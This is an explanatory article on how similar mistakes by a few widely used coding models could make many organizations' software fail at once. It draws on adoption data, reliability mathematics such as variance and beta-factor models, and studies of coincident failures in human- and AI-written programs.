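# Correlated failures when similar AI-generated changes reach many systems at once

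## How one source of code can make separate organizations fail together

Failures in different computer systems are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. One well-known cause is that many organizations run the same program. Coding models, which are language models that write or change software, may be another, because a small number of them now write code for a very large number of organizations. If a model tends to make the same mistake on similar requests, organizations that have never shared code can end up with the same flaw.

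Suppose a thousand firms each ask the same coding model for a login page. After a visitor enters the right password, a typical login page gives the visitor's browser a small token signed with a secret key, and the site then accepts the token as proof of identity. The model uses the same sample phrase as the key for every firm, and because the page works, every firm publishes it without changing the key. Anyone who learns the phrase can then forge a token for any user at any of the thousand firms. If a thousand programmers had each made a different mistake, an attacker would have had to find the mistakes one at a time, although programmers who copy from the same tutorials can also share mistakes.

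### What coding models and agents do

A program's source code is its written instructions. Most programs also read a configuration, which holds separate settings such as how long a password must be or who may open a file. Both the source code and the configuration can contain mistakes. An insecure default, such as the sample key above, is a setting or value that leaves a system exposed unless someone changes it.

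A coding model can write code from a request in ordinary language, such as a request for a function that sorts a list of numbers. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers train these models mainly on public open-source code, much of it from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The first version of one such collection, The Stack, holds 6 terabytes of code in 358 programming languages, and several openly released models were trained on it. Models from different companies may therefore have been trained on overlapping material, though the companies often disclose little about their training data.

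A coding agent is a coding model with tools that let it read a project's files, edit several of them, run tests and submit the result by itself. In *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, Kumari describes developers who have one agent fix a bug while another builds a feature and a third checks existing code.

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and a history of every change. Each recorded change is a commit. On a shared project, a person or agent who wants to change the code usually opens a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers can read and then accept ("merge") or reject. Automated tests commonly run first to check that the new code does not break what already works.

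Most software relies on other software. A login page, for example, may use one piece of ready-made code for encryption and another to connect to a database. Each piece is called a dependency, and programmers install most dependencies from package registries, which are public collections such as PyPI and npm where anyone can download a package by name. A coding model can therefore pass on a mistake through the packages it recommends, as well as through the code it writes and the settings it picks.

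### Five conditions for a simultaneous failure

Most shared mistakes never hurt many organizations on the same day. For that to happen, five things have to be true together:

1. Coding models generate the same defect repeatedly, in answer to requests from different organizations.
2. Many of those organizations accept it.
3. The defect is live in many systems during the same period.
4. A common trigger reaches those systems.
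5. Repair is slower than the trigger.

A latent defect is one that is present in a running system but has not yet caused a failure. The trigger is the event that makes it cause one, such as a date, an unusual input, a change in other software, or an attack. In the login example, the trigger might be a short script, posted online, that tries the sample phrase on every site it can find. A programmer can replace the key in minutes, but finding out that a site has the problem takes longer, and a script can try thousands of addresses in that time.

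Each condition is a matter of degree, and each reduces the number of firms that fail together. In an invented example, the model writes the sample phrase for 600 of the thousand firms and a real random key for the rest. Reviewers at 180 of the 600 notice and fix it, which leaves 420. Half of those sites are online when the script appears, so 210 are exposed. The script finds 168 of them, but 42 of those have already changed the key. The remaining 126 firms fail together. Halving the proportion that survives any one step would halve the final number, so a countermeasure can work at whichever step is easiest to change. A high rate of repeated defects therefore does not by itself establish a high risk of simultaneous failure. The following sections cover the evidence on each of the five conditions.

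### Copies, outages and repeated mistakes

Three different situations tend to go under the same name, and they call for different remedies.

In many of the best-known mass failures, the systems ran copies of one program. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world, all of which had received the same file. A supplier in that position can identify the bad file and withdraw it.

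A shared hosted service can also go down. If a cloud provider or a company that runs a coding model has an outage, all its customers lose the service at the same time, even if their own code has no faults. They recover when the provider does.

The subject here is a different case, in which separately generated code carries the same defect. The thousand login pages share no file, and their variable names and layout may differ, so a search for identical text could miss most of them. No supplier has a list of the affected firms, and no single update can repair all the pages. Even a careful inventory of the packages a firm runs will not reveal the flaw, because it is in code the firm regards as its own.

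These causes can overlap. If a coding model recommends the same faulty package to everyone, systems fail because they contain copies of that package, but there are so many copies because of the model. The usual term "software monoculture" covers both causes, since it describes many systems that share a component or a source of code and therefore share its defects.

### How much code comes from models

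Companies' own figures for how much of their code AI generates are the most quoted and among the hardest to interpret. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, first put the company's share at around 25%, and later at more than 30%. Both figures are self-reported and depend on Google's own rule for what counts as AI-written. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, he now considers the percentage no longer meaningful, since AI influences nearly every line that Google ships. He prefers to cite results, such as a 30% rise in submitted changes and a drop of about a third in reversals of earlier changes in the four weeks after Google launched Argon for its engineers. Fewer reversals would suggest that the average change is better, but they don't show whether the faults that still get through are the same ones that get through at other organizations.

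@IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), citing GitHub's annual report, says that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and over 40% in September, or about 110 million that month. Maintainers merged 90% of September's agent-assisted pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. In February, the agent-assisted ones had trailed the others, at 83%. GitHub sells a coding agent, so it too has an interest in the market it is reporting on. The share also counts a pull request to a hobby project the same as one to a bank's payment system.

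Outsiders estimating how much code agents write have to rely on marks the agents leave in public, such as a commit line naming the tool as co-author. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a commercial tracker's report, found such marks on 21% of the 1,805 most recent public pull requests in its November edition. Amplifying (2026) reported 17.8% of 1,990 for December. But the November edition also gives 30.1% for all public pull requests in October across 32 programming languages. Because the figures vary this much within one tracker and some tools leave no mark, it seems best to treat each figure as a rough minimum.

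The share is much lower in the older software that everything else depends on. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most-depended-on packages in sixteen registries. Commits with an explicit AI marker rose from 0.48% of the total in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The count excludes undeclared AI use and gives every commit equal weight, regardless of size. The result also depends heavily on which projects are included. Under the same detection rules, the share for the first half of 2026 was 3.57% in the wider set but 0.54% in fifteen large projects chosen by the analyst firm RedMonk.

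New projects are at the other extreme. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked at 12,794 projects that began after August 2025 and had at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten "stars" (users' bookmarks). They searched for instruction files written for agents, commits that listed an agent as an author, and pull requests from known agents. Between 72% and 76% of the new projects showed some sign of a coding agent, against 26% to 33% of 127,670 older ones. A single sign was enough to count a project, so these figures measure the share of projects that agents have touched, not the share of code they wrote. The new sample also leans heavily towards AI tools, whose makers are presumably keener on agents than most.

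These numbers are compatible if agents work mostly in new code and comparatively little in old, heavily shared packages. This pattern matters for correlated failure because the same mistake could appear separately in many new applications, each written for one owner, whereas a defect in a popular package reaches other organizations through copies of that package.

Surveys measure how many people use AI agents rather than how much code the agents write. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, reports much higher use, at 68% daily and 90% weekly. Some of the gap is probably due to Stack Overflow's respondents including students and academic researchers, although daily use was only 40%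 among its developers alone. JetBrains sells coding tools, including AI ones, but it reweighted its sample to correct for familiarity with its products.

### How concentrated the use is

Among JetBrains' respondents, 39% used Anthropic's Claude Code at work, 21% used GitHub Copilot, 16% used OpenAI's Codex and 12% used Cursor. Respondents could name several tools, but 31% of developers used Claude Code more than any other. In January 2026, the shares were 18% for Claude Code and 3% for Codex, so the code firms accepted in winter came from a rather different mix of tools than the code they accepted in summer.

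Claude Code, the leading tool, has a 39% share among developers, but the share of organizations with some code from it is likely to be well above 39%, because one user is enough to bring its output into a firm's code. If developers chose independently, a firm with ten of them would have at least one Claude Code user with probability 1 − 0.61¹⁰, or about 99%. Firms often choose one tool for all their developers, so the true probability is lower than 99%.

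Counts of public output look more lopsided, partly because of how the output is counted. Amplifying attributes 83% of all visible agent output to Claude Code, but that total combines commits with pull requests, and Claude Code signs its commits by default while several rivals do not. Among pull requests that agents opened themselves, Amplifying counts 5.1 million from Codex and 4.2 million from Claude Code. In the critical packages, Claude Code made up 57% of the declared tools and Copilot 28%, and roughly half of the Copilot marks appear to come from Microsoft's own repositories.

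Developers who use different tools may also be getting code from the same model. Even the users of a single tool may be using different models, since Copilot offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) found that 81% of developers used OpenAI's chat models and 45% of professionals used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so many were already using more than one provider. Google and Meta are partly outside this market because, according to Ji and colleagues (2024), they had built private coding models for their own employees.

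The best evidence against heavy concentration comes from GitHub's data on Copilot. Of the users who picked a model themselves, 61% used more than one in September 2026, up from 50% four months earlier. Customers on paid plans used 47 different models, and no single model received as much as a quarter of the requests. But one provider could still hold much more than a quarter, since the models that @IT lists as examples include three from Anthropic's Claude family and three from OpenAI's GPT family. The analysis also excludes developers who leave Copilot on its default setting and therefore share that default.

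## How correlation changes the risk when the average defect rate stays the same

If each of a thousand firms has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, ten will fail on average. The average is the same whether the firms fail independently or all depend on one coding model, but correlation makes years far from that average more likely. A hundred failures in one year and none in the next nine still average ten a year, but they are much harder to cope with than ten failures every year.

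### The spread in the number of failures

If each of n firms fails with probability p, the number that fail, N, has a mean of np whether or not the failures are correlated. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because, like N, it is a number of firms.

To find the variance of N, score each firm 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so that N is the sum of the scores. A single score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, where covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together. If any two firms' failures have correlation r, each pair's covariance is r p(1 − p), by the definition of correlation. With n firms and n(n − 1) ordered pairs,

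Var(N) = n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) r p(1 − p) = n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r].

When the thousand firms fail independently, r is 0 and the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9. The standard deviation is about 3.1, so most years have between 4 and 16 failures. The chance of 30 or more in a year is about one in five million.

Now suppose that all the firms use one coding model, which has a 10% chance of having a certain flaw. If it has the flaw, each firm has an independent 10% chance of failing. Otherwise no firm fails. Any one firm still fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and the mean is still 10. But two given firms now fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% that independence would give. The covariance is 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009, and dividing by p(1 − p) gives r ≈ 0.091. The formula then gives a variance of 909 and a standard deviation of about 30. There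 is a 90% chance that no firm fails and a 10% chance that about 100 do, so the number of failures is almost never exactly 10, the average.

Statisticians often express this as an effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1) r). Here it is about 11, so the share of firms that fail varies as much as it would among 11 independent firms. As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/r, which is also about 11, so an insurer covering a million such firms would be no better diversified than one covering 11 independent firms.

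For a thousand firms with p = 1%, other correlations give these results:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of N | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 4.4 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.091 | 30.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.001 would be nearly impossible to notice between two firms, but among a thousand firms it doubles the variance, because there are about half a million pairs and each adds a little.

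No firm can detect the problem from its own record, since its chance of failure is 1% in either case. The group's record can also mislead. If the habit comes or goes at random each year, the group has a 59% chance of going five years without a failure, and the shared model would then look safer than a thousand independent programmers.

Correlation alone raises the expected damage if the affected firms compete for help, but not if each failure does the same damage regardless of how many others happen that day. Suppose that the available specialists can repair 30 firms a day. If failures are independent, even a whole year's total would almost never exceed 30. If the habit causes its hundred failures all at once, 70 firms are still waiting after the first day.

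### Hard tasks make separate programs fail together

Programs can also fail together without a shared source. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models how such programs fail when the teams work independently but some inputs are harder to handle than others.

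For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on x. If two programmers are picked at random, their programs fail independently on that particular input, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, however, so the relevant figure is the average over inputs. Writing E for an average,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

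The first term is the chance that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task. If one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under changing conditions. If both coins have a 0.4 chance of tails half the time and a 0.6 chance the other half, the overall chance of tails is 0.5 for each coin, but the chance of two tails is 0.26 instead of 0.25.

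The gap can be far wider than that. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five possible inputs in which a random program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability 0.00003. The actual probability in the example is 0.0037, over a hundred times higher.

Correlation can matter even when the average failure rate is low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no program fails on nearly 99% of inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding programs to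 the vote makes a wrong result on that input more likely.

The same arithmetic applies to the thousand firms, with the state of the coding model in place of the input. The chance of failure is 10% in one world out of ten and zero in the rest, so its variance is 0.0009, which equals the covariance found above. The firms would therefore get the same result without a coding model if each employed its own programmer to write the same feature, and one feature in ten were tricky enough that 10% of programmers got it wrong. The mean would still be 10, r would be 0.091 and the standard deviation would be 30.

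Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to teams that use different development methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, because a task that is hard with one method may be easy with another. For a program written by method A and one written by method B,

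P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that defeat A tend to be easy for B, the pair fails together even less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and colleagues caution that nobody could justify assuming this in a real project, and they expect the covariance to be positive. Even so, mixing two methods does better on average than using one twice, provided the methods are equally good. If B is much less reliable than A, a pair of A programs may be safer than one of each.

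Suppose that half of the thousand firms switch to another coding model, which is equally likely to have a bad habit, independently of the first. The mean number of failures stays at 10, and the standard deviation drops from 30 to about 21. Failures now occur in 19% of worlds instead of 10%, because there are two models that can go wrong. But most of those worlds have about 50 failures, and only one world in a hundred has about 100. If both models learned their habits from the same public code, the covariance would be positive and the benefit smaller. How much smaller depends on how often different coding models make the same mistakes.

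### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers handle the same problem more simply in hardware. A nuclear plant may keep a spare cooling pump, but it is no use if whatever stopped the first pump also stops the spare. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes common-cause failures as several failures with one shared cause and credits the nuclear industry with leading the work on them.

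The beta-factor model adds one number, β, which is the probability that, if one component has failed, a common cause has made the others fail too. If a component fails with probability p, common causes account for βp and the component's own faults account for the rest. With p = 1% and β = 0.1, a common cause makes two pumps fail together with probability 0.1%, whereas two independent pumps would both fail with probability 0.01%.

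*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites reported values of β between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware. It also includes a calculation for a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail with probability below 0.1%. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if the components were independent, but has to fail less than 0.5% of the time with realistic common causes.

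The beta-factor model's main simplification is that a common cause makes every component in the group fail, as *Common Cause Failure Models*, product documentation from the software company PTC, explains. This describes a coding model's bad habit poorly, because some firms' reviewers will catch it. With β of about 0.092, the beta-factor model gives the thousand firms the same mean (10), correlation (0.091) and standard deviation (30) as the bad-habit example, but all thousand fail in about one world out of 1,090, and about nine fail in every other world. So p and r are not enough to determine how bad the worst year could be. That also depends on how many firms fail when the common cause is present, which pairwise correlation doesn't measure. Eckhardt and Lee had a related doubt about earlier models of redundant software, which tried to capture the whole pattern of joint failure in one correlation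 coefficient.

Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as components improve. If engineers mostly remove faults specific to one component, common faults make up a growing share of those left, though he found little hard evidence either way. The same could happen with generated code. In the beta-factor version of the example, suppose that better testing at each firm removes half of the firm's own faults but none of the common ones. The average number of failures falls from 10 to about 5.5 and β rises from 0.09 to about 0.17, but the probability that all thousand firms fail on the same day does not change.

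### When a good choice for each firm is worse for all

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 paper by Dan Geer and six co-authors, applied the idea to Microsoft Windows. It argued that when nearly every computer runs the same operating system, an attack that works on one machine works on nearly all of them, and the damage can spread faster than anyone can respond. Unlike a flaw in Windows, a coding model's habit would probably reach only some of the model's adopters. But in both cases, the risk to everyone depends on how many others have made the same choice, which a buyer has little reason to consider.

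Geer's argument requires an attack or some other shock, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that relying on one source can do harm even without one. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. Two recruiters make separate mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

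Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it. The firm that hires second bears the loss. The first firm, using a better ranking, is more likely to have already taken the best candidate. The second firm must then take the next name on the same list, whereas a recruiter's separate ranking would have given it an independent second opinion.

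The theorem does not establish how large the loss can be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) limits the loss in a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that when each firm chooses for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total. The proof requires that any two candidates are more likely to be ranked in the right order than the wrong one. If the advice can be biased to any degree, there is no limit on the loss.

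Neither result applies directly to code, because firms compete for the same candidates, but one firm's sound login page doesn't make another's worse. If the shared model has the same defect rate as the alternatives, a firm that adopts it is no worse off, and the group's expected loss rises only if joint failures do more damage than separate ones. A shortage of repair specialists would have that effect, since each adopter that fails in a bad year lengthens the wait for the others. A firm has no reason to consider that wait when it picks a tool. If the shared model also made fewer mistakes on average, that would offset some or all of the added harm.

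### What counts as independent

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that measured correlation depends on what the analyst means by independence. Suppose two AI models each answer 80% of test questions correctly. A simple baseline assumes that all questions are equally hard and that the models err independently. Both would then be right 64% of the time and wrong 4% of the time, so they should agree on 68% of questions. But if both models always get the easier half of the questions right and each has a 60% chance on the harder half, they would agree on 76%, even with independent answers on the harder half. Measured against the simple baseline, the extra 8 points would look like evidence of monoculture.

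Jo and colleagues tested how much allowing for question difficulty changes the measured correlation. They used two sets of multiple-choice results, one with 72 language models and 14,042 questions, the other with 451 models and 11,994 harder questions. The models showed widespread excess correlation when compared with baselines from earlier research, which did not allow for each question's difficulty. When they gave each question its own difficulty, most of that excess shrank substantially, and some of it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

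Finding little correlation after adjusting for question difficulty does not prove that the models are independent, because difficulty is estimated from the same answers. A question counts as hard if many of the models get it wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share would look like a hard question. Jo and colleagues found almost no correlation among OpenAI's models when they analysed only those models, but correlation among them appeared as other companies' models were added. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

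Some shared structure remained in the set of 451 models. They fell into two clusters, which matched their developers and model families better than their skill in particular subjects. For the set of 72, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or just too alike for the test to work. These results all come from exam questions. Jo and colleagues leave open what baseline would suit free-form text, and the same question presumably applies to code.

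Two careful analysts could find different correlations for the same thousand firms. One ignores the state of the coding model and finds a correlation of 0.091. The other takes into account whether the model has the bad habit and finds a correlation of zero, because once that is known, each firm fails or survives independently of the rest. Both are correct, and if the model has the habit, a hundred firms are down whichever figure is used. Anyone planning repair crews or selling insurance needs the 0.091, because they have to prepare before they know whether the model has the habit.

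The choice of baseline matters more for finding a remedy. If firms fail together because a task is hard, switching to another coding model will do little, because other models and human programmers tend to make the same mistake. Making the task easier would work better, for example with a login library that creates its own random key so that nobody has to write one. If the mistake comes from a particular model, some firms can use a different one, or the provider can correct it for everyone. One way to tell these causes apart is to give the task to programmers and models with as little in common as possible. If most fail, the task is probably hard.

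Asking the same model again can help if its mistake varies from one answer to the next. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why several classifiers trained on one dataset might all get the same case wrong. If the dataset lacks examples of that kind, training again on the same data will usually repeat the mistake, and only more data will help. If the mistake depends on random choices made during training, a new run can avoid it. Requesting code twice differs from training a model twice, but a similar distinction seems likely to hold. A coding model that always writes the sample key would write it in both answers. One that writes it in 60% of its answers would, if the two answers were independent, write it in both 36% of the time and in only one 48% of the time. When only one answer has it, the firm would still have to notice the difference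 and choose the right answer.

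## Whether different coding models make the same mistakes

If half of the thousand firms switch to a second coding model, their bad years become less severe only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Researchers have measured how much models' mistakes overlap by giving many models the same task and counting how often the resulting programs fail on the same inputs. Programs from different models fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent, but usually less often than programs from a single model.

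### Twenty-seven student programs

Researchers were checking whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs before coding models existed. In N-version programming, a 1980s scheme, separately written programs vote on the result. The scheme could be as reliable as its supporters hoped only if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program read a set of radar points, checked fifteen conditions, most of them geometrical, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every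 program on a million more random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworks the figures. On most of the 1,255 inputs, two to four programs failed. The most that failed at once was eight, on two inputs.

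About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers.

### The same task given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They used five agent tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, giving 69 configurations. The agents got the original specification, fifteen worked examples and a function for comparing rounded numbers, but no hints about which algorithms to use.

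Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 random tests. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. On the million inputs that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115.36 expected if their failures were independent. The difference is 29 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

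The ratio of 429 observed coincident failures to 115 expected under independence understates the dependence. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, so its failures would often coincide with others by chance. The other 47 programs had about 8,128 failures between them, so about 85 of the expected coincidences (10,469 × 8,128 / 1,000,000) involve that program. Without it, independence would predict only about 30. The observed number would hardly change, because the Pascal programs alone had 419 coincident failures, as did the Python programs alone and the Rust programs alone.

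Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Condition 9 is true when three of the radar points are too far apart to fit inside a circle of a given radius, and condition 14 combines two checks of the same kind. To check either condition correctly, a program must find the smallest circle that encloses all three points, but many of the programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

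If a triangle has no angle above 90 degrees, its smallest enclosing circle is its circumcircle. For a flatter triangle, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). The circumradius is the product of the three sides divided by four times the area. The sides are 10, √26 and √26, and the area is 5, so the circumradius is 260/20 = 13. If the specification gives a radius of 8, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will report that they don't. One Pascal program, written by Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, first checked that no two points were further apart than the circle's diameter. The example passes that check, since 10 is less than 16, and the program would then compute the wrong circle.

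The 200 acceptance tests were a weak defence against this, because a program that fails on 419 of a million random inputs has about a 92% chance of passing all 200.

Changing the agent did little to separate the failures. Among pairs of programs from different agents in which both failed at least once, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) for pairs from the same agent. Changing the programming language did no more to separate them, since 81 of 146 pairs in different languages (55%) also failed on identical inputs. Only 21 programs failed at all, and they can form 121 identical pairs (87 plus 34) only if sixteen share one set of failures and two others share another. So at least a third of the 48 programs failed together on the 419 inputs, across several agents and all three languages. The students' programs failed together on more inputs, but fewer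 of them failed on each one.

More than half of the programs got everything right, including all eleven from Codex, and 50 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents showed no positive correlation. A firm that switched agents could therefore have avoided the circumcircle error, though one run per configuration is too few to tell whether Codex would avoid it again.

### What voting could and could not remove

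Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures dropped from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. They take this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. The vote never failed in 11,844 groups (68%), while 56% of single programs never failed.

Most of the drop in the average comes from the one very bad program. Its 10,469 failures are 56% of the single-program total, and discarding it would have lowered the average to about 173. Voting lowered the average below that by a much smaller amount. It could not correct the circumcircle error when two of the three programs contained it. Groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419, so the shared mistake caused nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

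A vote between programs removes the failures that only one program has. Separate organizations don't vote on each other's code, but the failures left after a vote are the ones that would reach many of them at once.

### Twelve models on contest problems

A single specification can't show how common such mistakes are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompting style. The three styles were a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. The study excluded from its comparison the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

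For each pair of the remaining programs that had failed at least one test, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average by chance. The overlap score is the excess over this number, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance, so independent programs score about 0. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three, the score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3, the highest possible with ten tests.

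The average score on the ten ordinary tests for each problem was 2.04. In a typical problem, 65.9% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected under independence. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of such pairs to 71.78%.

Part of that rise comes from a higher maximum score, √(T − 1), which is around 4.4 instead of 3 with about 20.6 edge cases per problem. As a share of the maximum, the overlap went from roughly 0.68 to 0.77, which is still an increase, but a smaller one. The score also treats all tests within each category as equally hard, so part of the overlap may reflect only differences in difficulty, as with the exam questions that Jo and colleagues studied.

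The choice of model affected the overlap in failures between programs more than any other factor. Two programs from the same model had an overlap score 0.36 higher on ordinary tests, and 0.78 higher on edge cases, than two from different models. Prompting style made a difference of 0.03. Among pairs of models, the lowest score was 0.80, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while some pairs of weak models reached 2.40. The stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared.

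Nogueira and colleagues then simulated votes among three and five programs and compared the improvement with what independent failures would have given. Voting achieved 43% of that gain with three programs and 44% with five. When all the programs came from one model, it achieved only 27% and 24%, so adding two voters from the same model brought the result no closer to independence. The best pair of models reached 59% and 69%. In absolute terms, voting raised the chance of passing every test for a problem only from 88% with one program to 91% with five. No pair of models beat GPT-OSS alone, which scored 98%.

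Counting shared test failures can also miss shared mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen of the problems to find what went wrong in each. In one problem, where the answer depends on how values are arranged in a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the arrangement. In another problem, many programs counted step by step instead of using a single formula, and ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with that mistake, and the strongest models never made it.

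### Agreement on wrong answers outside programming

Earlier evidence comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. With three wrong options per question, random choices would agree a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often.

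Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. This doesn't necessarily contradict the contest results, where strong models overlapped least, because the two studies measure different things. A strong coding model may fail on fewer and more unusual tests, yet choose the same wrong option as another strong model when both get an exam question wrong. If the exam result carries over to code, better models will make fewer shared mistakes in total, but those that remain will be harder to avoid by switching provider.

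Multiple-choice figures can overstate how similar models are, because a hard question may have one tempting wrong option that attracts even unrelated models. The format can also create its own patterns. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) studied 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and the pattern depended on one small model. Code has no answer letters, so the contest and anti-missile results avoid at least that problem.

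Some studies suggest that coding models make different mistakes. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that different models, and even different sizes of one model, tend to produce different kinds of bug on the same task. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) gave ten small models 525 bugs from real Java projects. The best model repaired 112 of them, while 205 were repaired by at least one model. Each model had ten attempts per bug, so the group had a hundred, and the extra attempts alone would account for some of the increase. Even so, the other models repaired 93 bugs that the best model did not, so their failures were not entirely shared.

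The same experiment showed that agreement can be misleading. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues kept the ten candidate repairs that most resembled all the others, those ten included a working repair for only 25 bugs. Taking one candidate from each model raised the number to 97, and deliberately choosing dissimilar candidates raised it to 164. They call models' convergence on similar wrong code a "popularity trap". Part of the gap probably also arises because ten near-copies give fewer chances of including a correct repair.

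### From exercises to running systems

It is unclear how far these results apply to software in use. The anti-missile specification is about forty years old and well known to researchers, so models may have seen it, or discussions of its pitfalls, in training. Ron and colleagues also warn that the findings may not hold for other kinds of software, such as long-running services.

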